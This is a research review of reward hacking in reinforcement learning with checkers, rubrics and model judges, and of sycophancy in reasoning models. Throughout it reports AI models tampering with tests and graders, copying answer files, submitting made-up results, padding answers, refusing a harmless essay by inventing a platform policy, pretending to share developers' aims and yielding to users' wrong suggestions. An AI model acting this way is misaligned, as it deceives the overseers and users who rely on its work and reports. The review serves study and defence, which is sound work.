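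In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, one damaged checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient list insufficient, so longer answers were safer, and the policy learned to pad. One late answer cited eight features when three were enough. After 150 training steps, the checker scored the policy's answers at 0.940 on average, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

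A checker that looked only at the decision, as an answer matcher does, gave the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps, because the policy already got the decision right and every answer passed. The policy didn't exploit the checker, but its explanations didn't improve either.

The researchers also tried to predict the outcome before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The decision-only checker had an error rate of 0.504, about the same as chance, and the checker that rewarded padding had a rate of 0.208. A checker with 30% random noise had a higher error rate than the padding checker, at 0.308, but the noise only weakened the learning. So they also recorded whether each checker's scores were too high or too low on average. Using both measures and a short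 trial run to see how often the reward reached its maximum, they could predict which kind of failure would follow.

Rewarding sufficiency did harm in all ten replication runs, clearly so in seven, but they could not predict how much, and five planned attempts to explain the variation failed. The result still improves on Egashira and colleagues, who found no way to predict the kind of failure from error rates. The task is unusual because it has an exact answer about reasons, so the method needs to be tested on ordinary checkers.

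### One trick for many questions

Two checkers can accept the same number of wrong answers but differ in how many questions share the same wrong answer. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether this difference matters, using a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong two-digit string. In one condition each question had its own wrong string, and in another all 64 questions shared the same one.

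A simplified version of their mathematics shows why sharing should matter. Let V be the share of answers that pass. After training subtracts the average reward, a passing answer gets 1 − V and a failing one gets −V. If the policy gives the same wrong answer equally often to every question, and a share u of the questions accept it, the average push on that answer is

u(1 − V) + (1 − u)(−V) = u − V.

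If 60% of questions accept the trick and 40% of all answers pass, the push is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and the trick spreads. Once 70% of answers pass, the push is −0.1 and the trick declines. The push reaches every question only because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues' full formula also weights each question by how often the model gives the wrong answer to it and by how strongly the questions are linked through the parameters.

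Before reinforcement learning, wrong strings made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When every question had its own wrong string, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the model ended up 97.4% accurate. When all questions shared one wrong string, the share averaged 16.0% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%, and accuracy was 84.0%. With a larger step size, use of the shared string grew in all ten runs. When each question had its own parameters, the number of questions sharing a string had no effect.

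This could explain why Zhang's result conflicts with Helff and colleagues'. Zhang's weak tests let through bugs that varied from program to program, so rewarding a bug once would not make it spread, whereas listing the labels works on every one of Helff and colleagues' train puzzles. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and a multiplication table is very different from either experiment.

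Li and colleagues compared repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors, and the final accuracy differed by up to 38 points. This suggests that the repairs to make first are those that block a mistake the model repeats across many questions.

### Cheating learned from examples

All these policies started with some chance of producing the trick. A policy can learn it in the imitation stage, whose worked examples often come from a stronger model. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small test of this in *Countdown-Code*. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one program file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change it to an easier one, or interfere with the test. The researchers use a hidden check of the original puzzle to see which it did.

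They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers commonly filter such data this way, but the filter doesn't detect solutions that passed by interfering with the test. In about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated after failing to find an answer.

Without these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them on the examples before reinforcement learning. Cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts during training and exceeded 96% in the final test. Their real performance on the puzzle got worse during training. Meta's Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, even after training on the same examples.

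The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from o4-mini, almost always interfered with the test. A smaller Qwen model that discovered cheating by itself always changed the puzzle's target number instead.

Comparing models with and without the examples can't separate the effect of the cheats from that of the imitation stage as a whole, so Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Three small models generally started cheating later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the share of cheats affected only how soon cheating began, and all three versions ended up cheating about 80% of the time.

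The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems that the models had not been trained on in this form. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering the examples by whether the solutions were correct, rather than whether they passed the test, removes the inherited cheating. Correctness is easy to check for a number puzzle, but for most programming work a developer would need better tests than the ones the examples had already passed.

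### Tampering by frontier models

The small experiments imitate behavior that developers had already seen in much larger models. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that, while training on programming tasks, learned to pass tests by interfering with them rather than by fixing the code. Their paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, is mostly about detecting this by having another model read the first model's reasoning.

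Three months later, METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported similar behaviour in released models from several developers. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models altered tests or scoring code, or obtained an existing answer that the scorer used, and often succeeded. METR had tested its tasks on people and other models beforehand to make them robust to cheating. When asked, the models showed that they knew users didn't want this behaviour. Because METR tested the models after training, its examples don't show which part of training produced it.

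By June 2026, such cheating had made it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how one scores the attempts in which the model cheated.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured this behaviour in 13 models from four companies. Each model worked in an isolated computer environment on tasks such as searching logs or speeding up a program. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also contained shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied it. In another, R1-Zero found that the submission check never opened one of the files it required, and submitted an empty file along with made-up results.

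The rate of such runs ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model, cheated in 0.6%. Thaman calls this strong evidence that cheating is associated with training dominated by reinforcement learning, but says it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. R1-Zero learned from checkers alone, whereas V3 also had an imitation stage and learned from judges' preferences. Some of that other training may have discouraged cheating, which would explain part of the gap. A comparison with the final R1, which had both kinds of training, would have helped, but R1 wasn't among the 13 models.

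The two Claude models' zero scores on the standard tasks count against the idea that heavy use of reinforcement learning makes cheating inevitable. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, though, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%. The Claude models' increases are too small to be significant on their own, but rates rose for all 13 models. Helff and colleagues also saw rates rise with harder train puzzles.

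Thaman then hardened the environments to block these shortcuts by keeping the model away from the grader's files, checking each step separately, varying intermediate results and rejecting badly formed output. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading process had the largest effect of any single change, a 41.5% reduction, followed by limiting file access, at 36.9%. Thaman tested finished models, so it is not yet known whether a policy training for thousands of steps in such an environment would find the remaining gaps.

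Asking models not to reward hack may not work as well. A table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, lists a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025, suggests that cheating on tests can be more than a narrow bad habit that mainly wastes some of the developer's training. The researchers first taught a model about ways to cheat, through extra documents or prompts, and then trained it on a selection of Anthropic's own programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

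The trained model also misbehaved in tests unrelated to passing unit tests. Thaman describes broad misalignment, pretending to share the developers' aims, and acts resembling sabotage in some evaluations. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent with tools.

Anthropic deliberately supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected the environments, so the study doesn't show how often a model would learn to cheat unaided in normal training. It does show that an exploitable checker can affect a model's behavior outside the tasks it grades. For the argument about verifiable rewards, this matters more than a few points of lost accuracy, because a developer who switches from raters to checkers to avoid approval-seeking could end up with a model that deceives in other ways.

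The study found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied so that it covers more than chat, and telling the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable there. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour did not follow. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to treat itself as one that breaks rules.

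### Testing the checker before training

Policies find gaps in checkers by trial and error, and developers can search for gaps the same way before a policy does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests to use a piece of software), generated many kinds of wrong answers, and compared the faulty checkers' verdicts with those of stricter checkers.

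| Task | Wrong answers accepted, faulty checker | Wrong answers accepted, strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 56% | 0% |

Fixing the checkers step by step showed which repairs mattered. The faulty mathematics checker accepted the first matching number anywhere in a response. Requiring a marked final answer cut its errors from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest. For code, the useful repairs were ignoring printed text and adding hidden tests.

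The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Ray wrote both the wrong answers and the strict checkers that reject them. Ray also used a simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates instead of training a language model. The search found a rewarded wrong answer to a mathematics question within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Still, the method exposed a flaw in real software. Math-Verify, the library that Xin found rejecting correct answers because of a full stop, accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers in Ray's test. All ten mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer.

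Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of real data sets in which a program kept revising wrong solutions until the tests accepted one. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, and on at least 25% of those from R2E-Gym. An automated repair process then fixed 9 of 11 hackable tasks for a total of $3.60. Cost is therefore not a good reason to leave the gaps open, but someone has to verify the repairs, because model-written tests have often rejected correct solutions.

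If a gap remains after the audit, developers can still try to suppress cheating during training. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a small model from Microsoft's Phi family could overwrite its own evaluator, and after training it cheated on 99.9% of programming problems and solved 1.2%. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage that training assigned to answers that showed it strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Suppressing the same pattern only after training left cheating at 72.3%.

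Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each covered a single task or a few models. No training study yet covers long tasks with tools, where METR and Thaman saw models tamper with the grading.

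## What happens when language models are brought back as verifiers?

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek avoided this problem in R1's reasoning training partly by choosing questions whose answers could be checked that way. Developers who want to train a policy on medical advice, essays or proofs need another source of rewards, and a common choice since 2025 has been a second language model that grades the answers.

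A program can misjudge even a short answer. If the question is why ice floats and the reference answer is "ice is less dense than liquid water", a policy that writes "water expands when it freezes, so the same volume weighs less" is right but shares almost no words with the reference. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers on VerifyBench, a public collection of human-marked answers. Math-Verify, a mathematics library, gave the right verdict on 67.0% of them, OpenAI's o1 on 95.7%, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 84.0%. The collection includes answers in words, which Math-Verify has little chance of matching.

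Developers can give a language model verifier a reference answer, a rubric, or only the question. The less they give it, the more the reward depends on the model's own judgment, and the less the argument for verifiable rewards applies.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

The verifier receives the question, the policy's response and the reference answer. Its instructions are to compare the final answer with the reference, ignore differences in formatting, and output only yes or no. The software turns yes into 1 and no into 0, and training continues as it would with a checker.

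Part of the original argument still holds. The reference is fixed before training, so a rater's taste does not decide what counts as correct, and a user who hopes to hear that the sum is 20,000 has no influence on the reward. But the narrow version of the argument no longer holds, because a learned model now issues the score. That model also reads the response, so wording can affect the verdict, which can't happen when a program compares two numbers.

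Zhao and colleagues saw how much wording matters when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy, and using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare its responses with the references. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they later gave it 5,000 new questions, it answered 94.26% of them with only the same short phrase, of the kind that introduces a solution. The verifier marked about 90% of the policy's empty responses as correct.

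The simplified formula for a shared trick suggests why the phrase took over. If the phrase passes on 90% of questions and 40% of the policy's answers pass, the push toward the phrase is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and it stays positive until 90% of all answers pass. A small penalty on drift did not prevent the takeover in this run.

The researchers then tested a range of verifiers on five sets of questions, using ten trivial responses that were each a punctuation mark, a blank or a few opening words, so every acceptance was a false positive.

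| Verifier | Trivial responses accepted, average | Worst single case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM 7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The last column barely predicts the others. Qwen2.5 72B is about as accurate as GPT-4o on ordinary answers, yet it accepted trivial responses more than four times as often. Huang and colleagues saw the same mismatch, but they treated GPT-4o's verdicts as ground truth, and its failures here make that choice look less safe. A policy would still have to find the responses that GPT-4o wrongly accepts before it could exploit them.

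Zhao and colleagues suggest that large verifiers fail because they solve the problem themselves. They saw Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes work out its own answer and compare that with the reference, instead of comparing the policy's response. An empty response then passes whenever the verifier can solve the problem. To test the idea, they removed the question from the verifier's instructions so that it had nothing to solve. This worked best on math questions, whose answers could have been checked without a language model. Qwen2.5 72B's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general questions, where a verifier often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

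Having the verifier reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

Hardening the verifier worked much better. The researchers took 160,000 marked answers and added 20,000 responses cut off after the first sentence, all labelled wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten trivial responses, none of which appeared in its training data, and remained accurate on ordinary answers. This is a simple fix for a known weakness. But the test used only ten fixed strings, while a policy in training produces millions of responses. When the researchers searched a large collection of sentences for ones resembling the original strings, they quickly found new responses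 that GPT-4o wrongly accepted, including one that it accepted on half of the GSM8K questions.

Policies can still learn from verifiers of this kind, as Huang and colleagues showed when they added a small one to a checker. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ma and colleagues in which a verifier that reasons did better than a rule-based one on general reasoning questions. Ma and colleagues' model is the General-Verifier in the table, which accepted one trivial response on 87% of AIME questions. A verifier can therefore improve a policy in one run and still have a flaw that would ruin another run if the policy found it.

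### Scoring against a rubric

For many requests, nobody can write a single reference answer, but someone can list what a good answer should contain. Each question gets its own rubric, in which every criterion has a weight. The verifier reads the response and decides which criteria it meets, and the software computes

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising at least ten minutes under cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending ice. A response that gives the water advice, doesn't explain when to see a doctor, and doesn't mention ice scores 7/10, or 0.7. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to search for sources and write long reports, also lets the verifier give half marks for a criterion.

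A rubric keeps the advantage of a standard written before its author sees the policy's answer. It also specifies what the verifier should check, which leaves less room to reward a response simply for sounding good. But the criteria reflect the author's own idea of a good answer, and a network judges whether the response meets them. The policy can therefore exploit the verifier's mistakes or whatever the rubric leaves out.

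Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong one in others. A panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the same responses against the same rubrics, but the panel's marks never entered the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and worked out what fraction of their weight all three panel members rejected:

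exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits).

With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The starting values are high partly because the measure counts only new credits, and an unreliable verifier often reverses its judgments. The increase matters more because it means a growing share of the reward for new progress was undeserved. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase under the weak medical verifier, so the problem was not limited to a small policy.

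Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. A verifier may accept part of a criterion as the whole, such as crediting "cool the burn with water" when the rubric requires ten minutes of cooling. It may credit something the response only implies, or it may accept a related idea, such as a cold compress in place of running water. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but only about one-seventh as many. A better verifier therefore greatly reduces this half of the problem.

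A strong verifier helps much less with gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the policy trained under the strong verifier. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

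A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts that an answer about burns should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might contain. Under such a rubric, a policy gains by adding material and loses almost nothing when some of it is wrong. Over training, the share of "contains this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids this" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

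Rubrics thus bring back an old complaint about reward models, that they favour long answers, but the cause is different. Reward models may pick up the bias from raters who like length, whereas this scoring rule could produce it without any such preference because it rewarded content and barely penalised padding.

Several groups are working on remedies:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't fit itself to one fixed list. To detect exploitation, it compares the training verifier's marks with those of a stronger model from another family every 20 steps.
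- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed rubrics before training starts.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a verifier, which lets them see when a policy begins to exploit each one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop, which developers have lacked for tasks without a checker. They show the policy the rubric, collect the answers it then writes, and measure how probable the same policy finds those answers without the rubric:

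gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token.

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising long after that point. But the gap reflects only what the rubric asks for. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of the run, yet the panel still preferred the untrained model's medical answers when it judged without the rubric.

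### Judging without a reference

In the last arrangement, the verifier is given only the question and the response, usually with some general instructions about quality. It may write out its reasoning before it scores the response or picks the better of two. Little of the original argument applies to the reward itself, since a learned network both sets the standard and judges whether the response meets it. Part of the argument still holds for proofs, because a proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it, so experts can find the verifier's errors and train it to avoid them. They can't do quite the same for poems, whose quality depends more on the reader.

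Liu and colleagues tested whether verifiers that reason are harder to exploit. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and had it give about 164,000 responses a whole-number score from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen models to imitate those scores. Some of these gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

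r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller model's (an invalid output gets −1). If the gold judge gave 4 and the smaller model says 7, the reward is 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The verifiers therefore learned from a verifiable reward themselves, with another model's opinion as the reference answer.

Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these verifiers for up to 1,200 steps. With the verifiers that didn't reason, the policies followed the familiar overoptimization curve, nearly reaching the maximum reward while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger verifiers delayed the fall. Neither a penalty on drift nor a rubric written by the gold judge prevented it, although the rubric made the verifier agree with the gold judge more often.

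With the verifiers that reasoned, the gold judge's scores also kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. Most of the earlier experiments relied on a stronger model's independent score, and by that test the training succeeded. But the researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same pattern of tricks throughout. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on the habits a person should change to become successful, one trained model refused, claimed that a platform policy banned writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It then made up the text of the policy it had cited. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about such tricks, but it was still fooled.

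The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the benchmark family used to show R1's last-stage gains, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the baseline model's 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and o3 scored 92.4%. The policy reached only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another policy, trained against a verifier that compared pairs of answers, used similar tricks and reached 86.2% on those prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. The other two policies didn't do as well on the benchmark, so the strategy doesn't emerge equally from every starting model.

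This result also weakens other evidence, because researchers who lack a checker usually detect exploitation by asking a stronger model, and here two stronger models approved worthless answers. A falling gold score is still good evidence of exploitation, but a rising one is weak evidence of quality until people have read some of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used three judges from different companies, which makes a shared blind spot less likely, but they acknowledge they can't rule it out.

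Lai, Huang and colleagues, in *R-Align*, looked for the cause in the verifier's reasoning. They compared two open models that write out their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. The models scored almost the same on three standard benchmarks, but the same 8-billion-parameter policy improved when trained with one and collapsed when trained with the other. On one benchmark, where the verifiers scored 74.1% and 74.7%, 59.0% of the correct choices by the verifier whose policy collapsed rested on a poor reason, against 40.0% for the other. In one example, a user's presentation has gone terribly, and the verifier rightly prefers the kinder reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained against such a verifier would learn to write lists. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that their reasoning caused the different results.

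Lai and colleagues also found that a verifiable reward can worsen a verifier's reasoning. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier with a reward for the correct choice alone, its share of poor reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on the same benchmark. The verifier could earn this reward whatever its reasoning. Rewarding good reasons as well brought the share down to 29.2%, and they report that verifiers trained this way produced better policies in science, coding and general tasks.

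DeepSeek used a comparable safeguard in DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model released in November 2025. The verifier reads a proof, describes the problems it finds, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. DeepSeek trained it to match expert scores. A verifier could earn that reward by guessing the score and inventing the errors, so another model checks that the errors exist. DeepSeek then trained the policy against the verifier and also rewarded the policy for assessing its own proofs accurately. As the policy improved, DeepSeek used more computation to check its hardest proofs and trained the verifier again on the results.

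DeepSeek reported gold-medal-level scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition, using a large amount of computation at test time. An answer matcher can't grade proofs, and R1's training had left them out. The result is the strongest evidence so far that a verifier can work without a reference answer. However, it comes from a field where experts agree on what is correct, and a competition score doesn't show how many flawed proofs the verifier would accept from a policy trained against it for much longer.

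*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tries to make a weak verifier's job easier. Two copies of the same policy debate each other, and a smaller, frozen verifier picks the winner. The questions have reference answers that the training doesn't use, so the researchers can track how often the verifier recognizes a correct answer. They count a decline in that rate as reward hacking, and debate reduces the decline. It remains open whether debate would also help with essays, which have no reference answer to check against.

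### DeepSeek's position after R1

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later family of models than R1, describes using rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has stopped using reward models that output a single number, which it used briefly for R1. Instead, it prepares training data with rubrics, and the policy itself acts as the verifier by writing a judgment of each answer. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judgments while it learns its other tasks.

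DeepSeek has therefore kept its preference for checkers and come to distrust conventional reward models more, but it now has more confidence in language models as judges. In the R1 paper, it distrusted a model's scores for long, open-ended answers. *DeepSeek-V4* relies on such scores for those tasks, calls them "highly robust", and says they require few human annotations. DeepSeek publishes no measurements to support the claim about robustness.

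The design does address one of DeepSeek's two objections to reward models in the R1 paper, that retraining them takes extra resources. When the policy is its own verifier, there is no separate network to retrain, and the verifier changes along with the answers it judges. This resembles the constant retraining that kept PRIME's learned reward useful.

It is less clear that the design answers the other objection, about exploitation. If the policy has learned a false medical claim, it will write the claim and then, as verifier, give it credit. The same danger was present in Zhu and Kang's experiments with labels drawn from a model's own mistakes. Rubrics written by others and a small set of human judgments could correct some of these shared errors, but DeepSeek doesn't say how many they correct.

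DeepSeek has also replaced the mixed reinforcement learning that ended R1's training. For V4, it trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trains the final model to match them on answers that it writes itself. The training minimizes

w₁ · KL(final ‖ specialist 1) + w₂ · KL(final ‖ specialist 2) + …,

where each weight reflects how important that specialist is. No verifier scores the final model at this stage, so it can't discover new tricks there, but it would inherit any that a specialist had already learned.

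An experiment by another group suggests what those tricks might be. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared a model's answers to research questions before and after training on rubric rewards, and preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs. At most 1% of the answers it preferred passed a criterion against redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers covered more of what the questions asked for, and V4-Pro treated that as worth the extra length. GPT-5.6-luna, judging the same kind of comparison, did not. This test used V4-Pro as an outside judge, so it doesn't show that V4's own training rewarded padding. But if a policy grades its own answers and doesn't penalize redundancy, training would put little pressure on it to be concise.

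## Does taking raters out of training remove approval-seeking?

The broad argument for verifiable rewards combines two claims, that a checker puts no pressure on a policy to flatter and that the trained model has no tendency to seek approval. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the policy may have flattered before this training or may start to later.

### What a checker rewards

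If a user insists that the whole numbers from 1 to 200 add up to 20,000, a checker trains the policy to disagree, because agreeing earns no reward. The checker doesn't score any praise that comes with the right total, but training can still make praise more common if it happens to appear more often in correct answers.

A checker can even reward agreement with the user. Suppose every training question comes with a user's guess, the guess is right 80% of the time, and the policy can solve 60% of the questions on its own. Always copying the guess would raise the average reward from 0.6 to 0.8. The policy would learn to defer to users, and might keep doing so with users who are usually wrong.

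Competition mathematics questions rarely include someone's guess at the answer, so a policy trained on them gets little practice at deferring or disagreeing. How it responds to a user's opinion depends mostly on other training, or on how its new reasoning skills carry over to conversation.

### Sycophancy in reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, a skill they usually learn largely from verifiable rewards. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compares these models with ordinary ones on a test called SYCON-Bench. A user pushes back for five rounds in debates, in conversations that imply a stereotype, or after a question with a false premise. The test measures the round in which each model first abandons its position and how many times it changes sides.

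Across 17 models, reasoning models generally resisted sycophancy better than ordinary ones, while alignment tuning, which fits a model to people's preferences and instructions, made models more sycophantic. Both findings support the broad version of the claim. When reasoning models failed, it was often because they laid out a logical case without addressing what the user believed.

However, SYCON-Bench measures persistence more than honesty. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, the user never offers a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignores every objection gets a perfect score. In the debates, the researchers assign the model a side, and the user repeats one generic sentence of disagreement without making a claim that the model could endorse to please them.

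*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adopt a wrong answer when it is suggested to them. Six models were asked about 3,000 questions with right answers, then asked again with a wrong answer suggested by either the user ("I think the answer might be...") or a Stanford professor. Each model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often, in per cent, a model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one.

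| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |

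Reasoning made five of the six models less sycophantic, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in to users about twice as often when it reasoned. OpenAI's o3-mini, the only reasoning model of the six, was the least sycophantic when the models reasoned. That fits the idea that training on correctness teaches independence. But Feng and colleagues varied the prompt, not the training reward, and they didn't test a version of o3-mini without the reasoning training. The model also differs from the others in its data, size and other aspects of its development.

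All six models were more sycophantic on about 3,000 other questions that have no right answer, such as moral dilemmas. Checkers can't score such questions, so they cover only the kind on which the models were less sycophantic.

Reasoning can also help justify a sycophantic answer. Where reasoning strengthened the pull towards the suggested answer, Feng and colleagues found faulty logic, arithmetic errors and invented facts that supported it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five reasoning models that answer questions about images by putting them under pressure. On a set of pathology images, up to 95.7% of the reasoning was sycophantic after several rounds. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help or hurt. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with what it had produced without pressure, most of the sycophantic answers on one reasoning-heavy task became correct again. The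 study didn't include non-reasoning models, so it shows that reasoning models can be sycophantic, but not whether they are better or worse than others.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy directly, which is the goal of *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025). Success would show that rewards can reduce sycophancy, but not that training on competition mathematics does so as a side effect.

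No published study appears to isolate the effect of verifiable rewards on sycophancy. Such a study would have to train one copy of a model with a checker and another with a reward model, keep a third that gets neither kind of training, and test all three on the same mistaken users. R1-Zero was trained from its base model using only checkers, so the two would be a natural pair to compare.

### How the habit could outlast the raters

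A policy may flatter before any rater or checker has scored it. Language models learn from human text, which contains much deference and politeness, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Training on worked examples can strengthen the habit if the examples come from a model that has learned to please raters. Khalifa and colleagues showed that cheating in about 1% of the examples was enough to lead to cheating later. Flattery might spread the same way, though they didn't test it.

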